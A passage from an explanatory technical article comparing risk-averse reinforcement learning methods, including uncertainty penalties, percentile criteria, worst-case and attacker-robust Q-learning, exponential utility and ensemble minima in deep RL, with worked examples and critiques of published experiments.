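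The collapse at high ξ occurs because the agent can prefer a corner from which it has never hit to the centre, the best square on the target. If all five shots from a corner missed, its estimate and σ are both 0, so it scores 0 at any ξ. The centre, with 12 hits in 25 shots, scores 0.48 − 5 × 0.102 = −0.03 at ξ = 5.

The best ξ tends to rise with the amount of data. Between 100 and 2,500 observations, it rose from 0.5 to 1 or 2 with stochastic moves, and from 0.5 to 3 or 4 with deterministic moves. This makes sense because σ shrinks as data accumulate. If σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, 25 times as much data cuts it to a fifth, and a ξ of 2.5 then deducts as much as 0.5 did before. A large ξ is therefore most harmful when data are scarce, which is also when an operator might be most inclined to choose one.

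### The gas turbine

The second test used a gas turbine control problem with a continuous state. The researchers reduced the state to four numbers and divided each into four, five or six intervals, which gives 256, 625 or 1,296 discrete states. They gave the agent 10,000 observations in every case and averaged the results over 50 trials. In the table, "frequency" means the agent estimated probabilities from observed frequencies, and "uniform" means it started from a prior that treated all next states as equally likely.

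| Estimator | States | ξ = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 256 | 0.736 | 0.758 | 0.770 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| | 625 | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| | 1,296 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| Uniform | 256 | 0.720 | 0.767 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| | 625 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.771 |
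| | 1,296 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.779 |

Here even ξ = 5 did better than no penalty in every row. With 256 states and observed frequencies, the reward was still rising at ξ = 5, so the best ξ may be higher than any tested. With fewer states, there are more observations of each, which is probably why the penalty could be raised furthest on the coarsest grid without lowering the reward.

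Under a normal distribution, ξ = 5 would mean that the guarantee fails about once in 3.5 million cases. A designer is unlikely to need that much confidence to get the best average reward. More plausibly, σ was too small because it left out errors such as those from treating different turbine states as one. In that case, ξ was partly correcting for the missing error, and the nominal confidence level has little meaning.

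Schneegass and colleagues also list results for other learning methods with 100,000 observations. A neural network method did best, at 0.861, and the cautious agent came close with a tenth of the data. But the results may not be directly comparable, since even their risk-neutral agent, at 0.736 to 0.767, did better than most results for three older methods that had ten times as much data.

Across archery and the turbine, ξ = 0.5 beat ξ = 0 in all 14 rows. This is the most consistent result of the experiments, and it matters in practice because the method is most needed when an operator can't test many values of ξ on the real system. However, the researchers designed the archery test to contain the border phenomenon and expected it in the turbine. The same penalty would lower average performance where rarely tried actions are often good.

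### The canoe and the waterfall

Hans and Udluft tested the simpler version on the Wet-Chicken problem, in which a canoeist tries to get as close as possible to a waterfall without going over it. The reward at each step is the canoeist's distance from the start of the river, and going over the waterfall returns the canoeist to the start. The canoeist can drift, hold position, paddle back, or move left or right. There is no current at the left bank, but the turbulence is strongest there. At the right bank there is almost no turbulence, but the current is too fast to paddle against.

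States close to the waterfall give the highest rewards, but a randomly exploring canoeist seldom reaches them. If, by chance, none of the few recorded visits ended in a fall, a risk-neutral agent treats these states as safe and keeps returning to them. Hans and Udluft give this as a more general explanation of the border phenomenon, saying that problems arise wherever an environment has rarely visited states that could give high rewards.

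The canoe tests used rivers of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares and ran each policy for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Histograms for the smaller river covered 10,000 policies per setting, each from 40,000 observations, to show how often a method produces a bad policy, which an average would hide. Compared with the risk-neutral agent, ξ = 0.5 reduced the number of poor policies and raised the average reward. With ξ = 1, poor policies were rarer still, but the average reward was lower than at 0.5. An operator who will install only one controller, trained on one dataset, might reasonably accept the lower average.

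As in archery, a high ξ did badly when there was little data. Random exploration made this worse, because most records came from the start of the river, where rewards are low. The agent had the most data on that part of the river and therefore preferred it. Randomised policies did better than deterministic ones in all the experiments with a penalty.

### A negative ξ for exploration

A penalty on uncertainty discourages an agent from gathering the data that would remove the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Hans and Udluft reversed the sign of the penalty during learning, using a negative ξ to give uncertain actions a bonus. When the operator wants to stop exploring, the same program can produce a cautious policy with a positive ξ.

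One test was RiverSwim, a row of six states in which swimming left with the current earns a reward of 5 at the left end, while swimming right against the current can eventually earn 10,000 at the right end. Over 5,000 steps, with the best ξ for each version, the full-matrix method collected an average total reward of 2.59 million, compared with 0.62 million for the simpler one. Neighbouring states often lead to the same next state, so their errors are strongly correlated. The simpler version ignored these correlations and underestimated the uncertainty about the right end. If it had not found the large reward after a few tries, it kept to the small one.

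A third version added the uncertainty to the Q-values themselves on every pass, which spread the bonus from the far end back to the start. It collected 3.16 million, about as much as an established exploration method. However, its Q-values no longer represent expected returns. They can also grow without limit, so the researchers kept |ξ| + γ below 1. With γ at 0.95, ξ could be no lower than −0.05.

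A second test used a maze with a trap that carried a penalty of 10, which an overly optimistic agent kept incurring. At ξ = −0.1 the agent stopped exploring the trap after fewer than 300 steps, but at ξ = −1 it was still returning to it at the end of a 1,000-step sample run.

### Percentile optimisation

In 2007, Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, had independently proposed a closely related criterion. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of failure δ. The method then looks for the policy with the highest value y such that

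probability that the policy's true expected return is at least y ≥ 1 − δ

The probability describes uncertainty about the model, while the expected return averages over chance within each model. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) states that the criterion maximises the worst-case return at δ = 0 and the median return at δ = 0.5. Unlike ξ, δ therefore leads to a true worst case, provided the prior excludes impossible models.

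Finding the best policy under this criterion is NP-hard in general, even if the agent knows all the transition probabilities. Delage and Mannor found an efficient solution for when the transitions are known and the uncertainty about rewards is normally distributed. The problem then becomes a second-order cone programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves quickly. It maximises the expected return minus a multiple of its standard deviation (2 when δ = 0.023), the same form as the Siemens score.

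When the transitions are also uncertain, they use an approximation. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that its error is at most proportional to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. Even a large dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a small error if it has very few records of one action. The Siemens method has no such bound for its approximation, but it accepts a wider range of priors.

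A robust MDP can also provide a percentile guarantee. If the model set contains the true model with 97.7% probability, the policy achieves its worst-case return with at least that probability, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) leaves as an exercise to prove. The actual probability may be much higher, because a set that treats every state and action independently also allows for all the estimates being too high at once. Percentile optimisation can then guarantee a higher return with the same confidence.

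Mannor compared the approaches on a machine that wears out over 50 stages. In the last stage, running the machine costs 100 on average, but the variance of this estimate is 800. Repairing it costs 130, with a variance of 1 or 20 depending on the stage. In a single decision, a risk-neutral operator would keep the machine running. An operator who wants a limit that the cost will stay under with 99% probability would compare 100 + 2.33 × √800 = 166 for running with at most 130 + 2.33 × √20 = 140 for repairing, and choose the repair. Mannor plots the costs of the risk-neutral, worst-case and percentile policies as histograms but doesn't give averages.

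Later researchers continued to use the percentile criterion. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) applies it to the difference in performance between a new policy and the one already in use, so that the new policy is very unlikely to perform much worse. An industrial operator with a working controller may find this more useful than a guaranteed return. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* returns to worst-case planning because the percentile problem is too hard to solve exactly, and uses robust MDPs to approximate the solution.

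## Rules that move from the expected value to the worst case

Scores that subtract a variance or a standard deviation rank actions by uncertainty alone at their most cautious setting, and can rank Safe above Middle. In the rules below, the most cautious setting is a worst case, so a designer can move from the expected value towards it by changing one number. These rules guard against bad luck or interference in the environment, not against sampling error, so the agent does not become less cautious as it collects data.

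### Giving bad surprises more weight

After each step, a Q-learning agent compares the target with its old table entry. The difference between them, known as the temporal difference, is positive when things went better than the agent expected. Ordinary Q-learning moves the entry by the learning rate α times this difference, whatever its sign. Malfaz and Salichs (2011), in *Learning to avoid risky actions*, describe a rule by Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) that treats the two signs differently:

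new Q = old Q + α × (1 − κ) × difference, if the difference is positive

new Q = old Q + α × (1 + κ) × difference, if it is negative

The parameter κ (kappa) lies between −1 and 1. When κ is 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and when it is above 0, the agent is cautious. In the taxi example, the entry for the station was 20. With α at 0.2 and κ at 0.5, a target of 21.5 raises the entry to 20.15, compared with 20.3 under ordinary Q-learning. A target of 18.5 lowers it to 19.55, compared with 19.7.

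With repeated trials and a shrinking learning rate, the entry settles where the weighted upward and downward moves balance. Suppose three in four station passengers pay 7, the rest pay 19, and no further state follows. At κ = 0.5 the entry settles at 8.2, because 0.25 × 0.5 × (19 − 8.2) equals 0.75 × 1.5 × (8.2 − 7). This value lies between the worst fare of 7 and the mean of 10.

For an action with two equally likely payoffs, the balance point is the mean minus κ standard deviations. Middle is therefore worth 8 − 2κ and Gamble 10 − 10κ, the same as in the score with ξ, but with κ in place of ξ. The agent picks Gamble when κ is below 0.25 and Middle when it is above. It never picks Safe, because κ cannot exceed 1 and the score with ξ led to that mistake only when ξ was above 1.5.

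As κ approaches 1, the weight on good surprises falls to 0 and the weight on bad ones rises to 2. In the limit, an entry can only fall, as in Heger's update, but each step closes only a fraction 2α of the gap. When κ is just below 1, an entry can still recover from a faulty reading, but slowly. At κ = 0.99, a bad surprise counts 199 times as much as a good one of the same size.

This rule also handles one case that Karakoulas's score got wrong, the two taxi fares that always add up to 26. The temporal difference compares the old entry with the sum of the reward and the next state's discounted value. If the state records the first fare and γ is close to 1, that sum is always 26, so the entry settles at 26. If the second fare always equals the first, the total is 14 or 38 and the entry settles at 26 − 12κ. Karakoulas's score gave both cases −12.75.

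Over many independent steps, however, the total deduction for risk grows faster than the standard deviation of the total reward, as it also does when a standard error is subtracted at each step. At κ = 0.2, the agent deducts 200 over 100 rounds of Gamble, while the standard deviation of the total is only 100.

The κ rule passes the temporal difference through a function made of two straight lines. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* extends this to other utility functions. With a suitable utility function, the agent reproduces patterns psychologists have found in people, such as different attitudes to risk for gains and losses.

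### Remembering the worst result

Malfaz and Salichs took their own rule from the emotion of fear. Someone who likes mushrooms but was once poisoned by them may never eat them again, even though most mushrooms did no harm. Their agent keeps two tables. One holds ordinary Q-values, and the other holds worst-case values that it updates in almost the same way as Heger's agent. It then ranks actions by

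d × ordinary Q + (1 − d) × worst Q

where d is the "daring factor", between 0 and 1. The agent uses this mixture only for actions whose worst value is at or below a threshold that the designer sets. It ranks all other actions by their ordinary Q-values.

Without the threshold, Middle scores 6 + 2d and Gamble scores 10d, so the agent picks Gamble when d is above 0.75 and Middle otherwise. Malfaz and Salichs state that at d = 0 their algorithm is the same as Heger's. With the threshold, this is true only for actions whose worst outcome is at or below it. If the threshold is −12, the agent values a gamble between 20 and −11.9 at its mean of 4.05 for any d, so an agent with d = 0 would prefer it to a guaranteed 3. If the loss were −12, the same agent would value the gamble at −12.

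The researchers tested the agent in a text-based role-playing game. It had to keep its hunger, thirst and weakness low, and its reward was the change in its wellbeing, defined as 100 minus the sum of the three. Food, water and medicine each removed one need. An elixir removed all three 95% of the time, but otherwise raised each by 4, lowering wellbeing by 12. The agent learned for 45,000 steps, then acted for another 30,000 with its tables fixed while the researchers lowered d in stages.

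At d = 1, the agent drank the elixir whenever it was hungry or thirsty. At d = 0.8, it still drank the elixir 21 times, probably when it was thirsty, since water and elixir then had similar values. At low values of d, it stopped drinking the elixir and also stopped fetching it, because the worst-case values of the fetching actions had fallen too. When the agent was weak, it chose medicine at every value of d.

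Malfaz and Salichs ran only one trial and proposed judging the results by the number of poisonings. This measure is noisy because an agent that drinks the elixir 21 times is poisoned about once on average but has a 34% chance of never being poisoned. The number of drinks is better evidence that the factor works as intended.

With two tables, the designer can change d at any time without further learning, whereas each value of κ requires new Q-values. But neither table describes what the agent will actually do, because the ordinary table is computed as if the agent will always maximise the mean, and the other as if it will always maximise the worst case.

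This is the same inconsistency as applying the Siemens penalty only at the end. With d at 0.5 and γ close to 1, an agent may turn down a certain 8.5 to reach a state with two actions. The first has a mean of 10 and a worst result of −20, and the second always returns 8. Continuing scores about 9, the average of the first action's mean and the second action's worst result. In the next state, however, the first action scores −5, so the agent takes the 8.

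### An attacker who sometimes takes control

A power grid or a traffic network can fail because someone has taken control of part of it. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, designed a form of Q-learning for such systems. The designer assumes a probability p that an attacker will choose the next action, and that the attacker will pick the worst one available. The target becomes

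r + γ × [(1 − p) × highest Q(s′, b) + p × lowest Q(s′, b)]

over all actions b in the next state. For the taxi that earned 8 and reached a suburb with estimates of 15 and 10, a p of 0.1 lowers the target from 21.5 to 8 + 0.9 × 14.5 = 21.05.

At p = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At p = 1 the agent assumes it will never choose again after the present action. Unlike Heger's worst case, this one takes the minimum over the agent's own actions and still averages over the outcomes of chance. The single choice between Safe, Middle and Gamble has no next state, so the agent picks Gamble at every p. If the choice came one step later, the attacker would pick Safe, which has the lowest mean, and the state would be worth 10 − 5p.

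Under Heger's criterion, the agent had no reason to move away from a cliff if a gust could push it towards the edge anywhere on the grid. Under the attack rule, keeping a distance is worthwhile because an agent two squares from the edge falls only if the attacker takes control twice in a row. With p at 0.1, this has a probability of 1%, compared with 10% for a single attack.

The agent can learn this without suffering an attack, because p and the attacker's aim are part of the update. That is an advantage over Heger's agent, which usually has to experience a disaster first. Klima and colleagues proved that the values converge for any fixed p. If p falls to 0 during learning, the values converge to the ordinary Q-values.

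In one test, two agents steered a robot across a grid with puddles, one controlling vertical moves and the other horizontal moves. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and a puddle carried a penalty of 100 and sent the robot back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of 6 moves. With p at 0.01, the path was also 6 moves long but stayed further from the puddles, and with p at 0.1 it took 8 moves. The two extra moves add a penalty of 2, so the detour lowers the expected total penalty once it prevents a fall in slightly fewer than 2 of every 100 trips, counting the moves repeated after a fall.

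Klima and colleagues then trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks and tested it for 50,000 episodes with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 per state. In the puddle world, their version of Q-learning did best over the whole range. On a cliff-walking grid, it did about as well as some existing methods. They attribute this to the grid's small number of safe routes.

A designer rarely knows the true probability of an attack. When the researchers trained with p fixed at 0.1 and varied the actual attack rate, their methods still beat the others in most cases. However, the attacker in these tests was the kind assumed in training, and only its frequency differed.

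### Exponential utility

Karakoulas's score approximates exponential utility. An agent can also use the exact formula,

score = −(1/β) × log E[e^(−βX)]

where E is the average over the possible values of the return X, log is the natural logarithm and β (beta) takes the place of the earlier λ. As β grows, the lowest payoff dominates the average, and the score approaches the worst case. The table compares the exact score for Middle and Gamble with the approximation, the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Safe always scores 5.

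| β | Middle, exact | Middle, approximate | Gamble, exact | Gamble, approximate | Choice by exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.98 | 7.98 | 9.50 | 9.50 | Gamble |
| 0.1 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 5.66 | 5.00 | Middle |
| 1 | 6.67 | 6.00 | 0.69 | −40 | Middle |
| 10 | 6.07 | −12 | 0.07 | −490 | Middle |

The agent picks Gamble when β is below about 0.043 and Middle when β is higher. It never picks Safe, whereas the approximation ranks Safe above Middle when β exceeds 1.5.

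The exact score avoids this mistake because e^(−βX) falls whenever X rises. Raising any payoff therefore lowers the average inside the logarithm and raises the score. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) lists this monotonicity as a basic property of the measure. Cutting Middle's higher payoff from 10 to 7 raised Karakoulas's score, but it lowers the exact score at β = 1 from 6.67 to 6.38.

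Like the variance penalty, exponential utility adds up over independent gambles but depends on the unit of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the threshold drops from 0.043 to 0.0043. The κ rule, the attack rule and the daring factor without a threshold do not depend on the unit.

Discounting causes another difficulty. If the agent applies the formula to the total discounted return, a payoff k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, which is equivalent to multiplying β by γ^k. With β at 0.06 and γ at 0.9, the agent picks Middle if the choice comes now, but plans to pick Gamble if the same choice comes four steps later, when the effective β is 0.039. Its policy therefore has to change with time, even in a problem that stays the same. Mortensen and Talebi avoid this by applying the formula at each step to the value of the next state.

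### Is the middle of the scale a good compromise?

Exponential utility leads from the expected value to the worst case, but a designer may also want every setting in between to be a sensible trade-off. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, argue that it does not guarantee this. In their example an agent chooses between three actions with uncertain costs:

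| Action | Possible total costs | Mean cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equal chance | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 in 98% of cases, 0.01 or 2.01 in 1% each | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | always 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

At β = 0.1 the agent picks action 2, although action 1 has a lower mean cost and a lower worst-case cost. Coraluppi and Marcus conclude that the rule does not trade off the two objectives effectively.

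This objection is weaker than it may seem. Action 2 has an average cost 0.01 higher, but it cuts the chance of a cost of about 2 from 50% to 1%, a trade many operators would gladly accept. It looks inferior only if you judge actions by the mean and the worst case and ignore how likely the worst case is.

Coraluppi and Marcus propose minimising the mean cost subject to a limit on the worst cost. Loosening the limit enough gives the risk-neutral policy, and tightening it as far as possible gives a minimax policy. In the example, a limit of 2 selects action 1, a limit of 1.5 selects action 3, and no value of the limit selects action 2. This rule suits an operator with a hard budget, but the controller needs a model of the system and must track the costs so far, because they determine how much of the budget remains.

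### Learning exponential utility from samples

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed a Q-learning algorithm for exponential utility without discounting. It suits tasks such as games, which end at some point and give no natural reason to value later rewards less. With step size η (eta), the update is

new Q = old Q + η × [1 − e^(−β × difference)]

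where the difference is again the temporal difference. At β = 1, a difference of +5 raises the entry by 0.99η, while a difference of −5 lowers it by 147η. The κ rule could never weight two surprises of equal size so unequally unless κ were very close to 1.

Without discounting, a high β can give every option a score of minus infinity. Suppose a taxi loses 1 for every minute it waits, and a passenger arrives each minute with probability one half. The mean loss is 2. The score is −3.1 at β = 0.5, but from β = 0.69 onwards it is minus infinity, because the exponential weights grow faster than the chance of a long wait shrinks. The algorithm therefore returns minus infinity if the temporal difference goes outside set limits.

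Su and colleagues also use a second measure, entropic value-at-risk, which is always finite in such tasks. The designer sets a risk level c between 0 and 1, and the algorithm takes the highest value over all β of

score at β − (1/β) × log(1/c)

At c = 1 this is the expected value, and as c approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. It also scales with the unit of reward. For a single choice, it equals the lowest expected reward over all models whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true model is at most log(1/c). An agent that uses it to guard against bad luck therefore ranks actions in the same order as one that guards against errors in its model up to that fixed limit.

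The researchers tested the algorithm on a cliff-walking grid where a move goes as intended 91% of the time. At c = 0.2, its estimates came close to the exact solution after about 20,000 samples, and the standard deviation across six runs with different random seeds was only 0.015.

The comparison of two risk levels is less convincing. Over 48,000 episodes, the policy for c = 0.2 had a mean return of 1.92, and all its returns were above 0. The policy for c = 0.6, which should be less cautious, had a mean of −0.074. Entropic value-at-risk always lies between the worst return and the mean, so the first policy is better at c = 0.6 as well. Either the algorithm had not found the best policy at that level or the reported figures contain an error. The experiment therefore supports convergence at c = 0.2 but gives little evidence about how caution trades off against reward.

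### How much the probability of a loss matters

These rules can rank Gamble the same way and still treat rare losses very differently. The table gives the settings at which each rule ranks Gamble first among the original three actions, and those at which Middle scores below Safe if Middle also has a small chance of yielding −100. The daring factor has no threshold, and in its case the agent has already experienced the loss.

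| Rule | Gamble first | Middle below Safe, loss 1 in 1,000 | Middle below Safe, loss 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted surprises | κ below 0.25 | κ above 0.932 | κ above 0.99993 |
| Daring factor | d above 0.75 | d below 0.973 | d below 0.972 |
| Exponential utility | β below 0.043 | β above 0.046 | β above 0.12 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | c above 0.969 | c below 0.938 | c below 0.79 |

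With the daring factor, the probability of the loss makes almost no difference, because one of the formula's two terms depends only on a single past event. Even a fairly bold agent with d = 0.95 would avoid Middle because of a loss expected once in a million tries.

The κ rule is at the other extreme. If the loss becomes a thousand times rarer, bad surprises need about a thousand times as much weight relative to good ones before the agent avoids Middle. With exponential utility, β has to rise less than threefold. Exponential utility would therefore be easier to set than κ for an operator who worries mainly about rare disasters, but its sensitivity to rare losses also makes it harder to learn.

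### What caution costs in data

Mortensen and Talebi studied how many samples an agent needs to learn its Q-values under exponential utility. Like Karakoulas's agent, theirs has a simulator, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. They proved that in the hardest problems the number of samples grows at least in proportion to

(S × A / ε²) × e^(β/(1 − γ)) / β²

apart from smaller terms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the largest error the designer accepts. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.9 it is 10, and raising β from 0.5 to 1 makes the bound about 38 times larger. With β at 1, doubling the horizon to 20 multiplies it by about 22,000.

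The proof uses actions that lead either to a state with a reward of 1 at every step or to a state with a reward of 0 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the good state has a value of 10 and the bad one has a value of 0. At β = 1, the bad state has e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight in the average as the good one. A 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching the bad state lowers the score from 10 to 9.3, but lowers the mean by less than 0.0005. The agent needs tens of thousands of samples of a single action to tell whether that chance exists.

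Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the simulator and then solves the resulting model. They proved that it succeeds with a number of samples that grows with e^(2β/(1 − γ)). At β = 1 and γ = 0.9 this factor is about 490 million, far above the corresponding factor in the lower bound. Because the lower bound applies to every algorithm, none can avoid exponential growth in the hardest problems. Mild caution takes far fewer samples. At β = 0.1 with the same γ, the exponential factors in the lower and upper bounds are only 2.7 and 7.4.

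This cost comes from caution about outcomes, not about sampling error. The agent's goal depends on rare events, which seldom appear in a sample.

A similar cost appears when an agent values an action by the worst of a few simulated next states. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, develop this method, which Patel and Ruszczyński also use, for tasks with a fixed number of stages. In terms of rewards, their agent draws N next states and computes

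(1 − w) × average value in the draw + w × lowest value in the draw

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The score is the expected result over all possible draws. At w = 0 it is the ordinary mean. At w = 1 it approaches the worst case as N grows, but the researchers intend N to stay small and fixed. With two draws, Gamble is worth 10 − 5w and Middle 8 − w, so the agent picks Gamble when w is below 0.5. Even at w = 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 would lower Middle only from 7 to about 6.8, still above Safe.

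With this method, a single draw gives an estimate that is correct on average, whereas estimates of most other risk measures from a few samples are biased. The expected lowest of two draws is a well-defined goal in its own right, so the agent does not have to increase N to approximate another quantity.

Ruszczyński and Zhang measure learning by regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one over K episodes. Their agent represents each state and action by d features, which lets it handle problems too large for a table. Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that with high probability the regret is at most proportional to

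d^(3/2) × H × N^(H − 1) × √K

where H is the number of stages. With two draws and ten stages, N^(H − 1) is 512, and with four draws it is 262,144. Since the average regret per episode falls with the square root of K, offsetting a factor of 512 takes about 262,000 times as many episodes.

The power of N arises because the weights on bad states multiply over H − 1 transitions, while the agent still visits those states only as often as before. If a bad state has a small probability q, the chance that it appears among N draws is up to Nq, so the worst-case part of the score gives it up to N times its normal weight at each transition. A smaller w limits the effect. With two draws and w at 0.5, the weight is at most 1.5 times normal per transition, or about 38 times normal over nine transitions, although the published bound does not include w. The bound is an upper limit, so the agent may learn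 much faster than the bound guarantees. By contrast, Mortensen and Talebi proved that the growth in their setting is unavoidable.

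## Variance penalties and worst-case choices in deep reinforcement learning

When an agent keeps its Q-values in a table, it can count how often it has tried each action and use the count to calculate a standard error. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that computes a Q-value from a description of the state, such as a camera image. The agent may never see the same image twice, so it has no useful count. The network also gives an estimate for every image, even one unlike its training data, without showing how reliable the estimate is.

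### Disagreement between networks

The usual substitute for a count is an ensemble of networks trained on the same task, each from different random starting weights and often with the data in a different order. The networks end up with similar estimates where data are plentiful, because they all fit the same data, but their estimates can differ widely where data are scarce, because they depend more on the starting weights. The variance of these estimates then replaces the sample variance.

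Suppose five networks value an action at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10, the sample variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so an agent that subtracts one standard deviation gives the action a score of 8.42. Adding networks gives a more precise estimate of the spread, but only more data can shrink it. The spread therefore behaves like the standard error of the station fares, even though it is calculated as a standard deviation.

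A network that minimises its squared prediction error learns the average payoff, so disagreement between networks does not measure the variance of outcomes. After many trials of Gamble, which pays 0 or 20, all five networks would value it at about 10. The variance of their estimates would be close to 0, while the payoffs would still have a variance of 100. An agent that penalises only disagreement would then choose Gamble over Safe and Middle, so an operator who worries about single bad outcomes needs a different penalty.

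Like Karakoulas's variance penalty, disagreement among the networks misses errors that all the estimates share. The networks usually have the same design and learn from the same records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be.

### The lowest estimate as a penalty

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train two Q-value networks and use the lower of the two estimates. This looks like a worst-case rule, but it is also a variance penalty, because for any two numbers a and b

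lower of a and b = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them if the formula divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n. For estimates of 8 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the lower estimate is the mean minus one standard deviation. If the formula divides by n − 1, as for the station fares, the standard deviation is 2.83 and the lower estimate is the mean minus 0.71 standard deviations.

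No such identity holds for three or more estimates, but the average penalty is easy to calculate if the errors are independent and normally distributed. The figures match those for the optimizer's curse, with the sign reversed.

| Number of estimates | Average distance of the lowest below the true mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
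| 100 | 2.51 |

The size of the ensemble therefore affects how risk-averse the agent is. Going from two networks to ten, perhaps to get better estimates, also makes the penalty almost three times as large. If the agent subtracts ξ standard deviations instead of taking the minimum, adding networks leaves the average penalty roughly unchanged. The penalty from taking the minimum is smaller when the networks share errors. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.75, every distance in the table halves.

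The minimum has one clear advantage over subtracting a standard deviation, which can score an action below every network's estimate. Suppose five networks value an action at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 26. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 8.9, so subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.1, and the agent would choose a guaranteed 5 instead, even though every network values the action above 5. The minimum is 6, so an agent using it would choose the action.

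### Correcting overestimation without avoiding risk

Taking the lowest estimate also counteracts the overestimation that comes from choosing the highest Q-value, and Lan and colleagues designed Maxmin Q-learning for this purpose. Their agent keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest for each action and then uses the highest of these. Suppose several actions are all worth 0 and every estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With two actions, the value the agent uses averages 0.56 when N is 1, −0.10 when N is 2 and −0.43 when N is 3. With ten actions, it averages 1.54 when N is 1 and 0.67 when N is 2. The N needed to remove the bias therefore depends on the number of actions.

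In this example, the actions are equally uncertain, so taking the minimum lowers all their estimates by the same amount on average. This corrects the bias without favouring any action. When the uncertainties differ, taking the minimum becomes risk-averse. Suppose one action is worth exactly 5, and the estimates of another average 6 with a standard deviation of 4. The lower of two estimates for the second action averages 3.7, so the agent will tend to choose the first, although the second has the higher expected value.

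Averaging the estimates reduces overestimation without penalizing the action whose value estimate is less certain. The mean of ten independent estimates has a standard error of 0.32, which cuts the overestimation for two equal actions from 0.56 to 0.18. Averaging is therefore enough if the designer only wants accurate values, but taking the minimum makes more sense if the agent should also avoid actions whose value estimates are uncertain.

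### One parameter for optimism and pessimism

The Siemens researchers reversed the sign of their penalty to make an agent explore. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, do the same with neural networks. Their agent looks for the policy with the highest

mean Q-value + λ × √U

where U is the variance of the Q-value that comes from model uncertainty. A positive λ (lambda) rewards uncertainty and a negative one penalises it, so λ is ξ with the opposite sign.

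The agent trains five networks that predict the next state and the reward. Each generates imagined experience, from which a separate Q-network learns Q-values. The mean Q-value is the average over the five Q-networks, and one more network estimates U.

U has to include uncertainty about later states as well as the next step. Zhou and colleagues had an earlier equation that passed this uncertainty back from later states but could overstate it. Suppose a taxi is equally likely to reach the suburb or the airport, and the errors in their estimated values are independent, each with a variance of 25. With γ at 1, the earlier equation averages the two variances and gives 25. But the taxi's expected value is the average of the two values, so the errors partly cancel and the true variance is 12.5. Luis and colleagues derived an equation that subtracts the excess. It is exact if no state can recur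 within an episode and the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent. In their small example, the true variance is 15.7 and the earlier equation gives 21.3.

This equation was hard to use with neural networks because the local uncertainties it needs came out too small to train on. The researchers instead used the disagreement between the five Q-value networks, summed over all later steps. Each Q-value already covers the later rewards, so this approximation counts some uncertainty many times. If the networks' disagreement has the same variance v in every state and γ is 0.99, U is about 49v. A λ of −1 then subtracts about seven times the ensemble's standard deviation. The same λ can therefore produce very different amounts of caution, depending on how the agent estimates U.

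The researchers tested exploration with λ set to +1. They used DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses between left and right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by always going right. In a grid with 20 rows, an agent moving at random would reach it less than once in 500,000 episodes. The version with the exact equation, which is practical in small grids, had the lowest total regret at every grid size.

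The approximation did best on four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards. One task was to swing up a pendulum, with a penalty for using force. Agents that maximised the mean Q-value did not explore enough to find the reward. An agent that used only the ensemble's disagreement at the current state found it in only some runs.

### Where extra pessimism helped and hurt

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset has the opposite problem. It will overestimate some actions that are missing from the data, and it can't try them to find out. Luis and colleagues therefore set λ to −1 and trained agents on 12 datasets from three simulated robots. The recorded behaviour ranged from random movement to a mixture of mediocre and expert control.

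They also combined their penalty with the minimum. In one set of runs, they trained one Q-value network for each of the five models. In the other, they trained two per model and used the lower estimate. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is an expert's.
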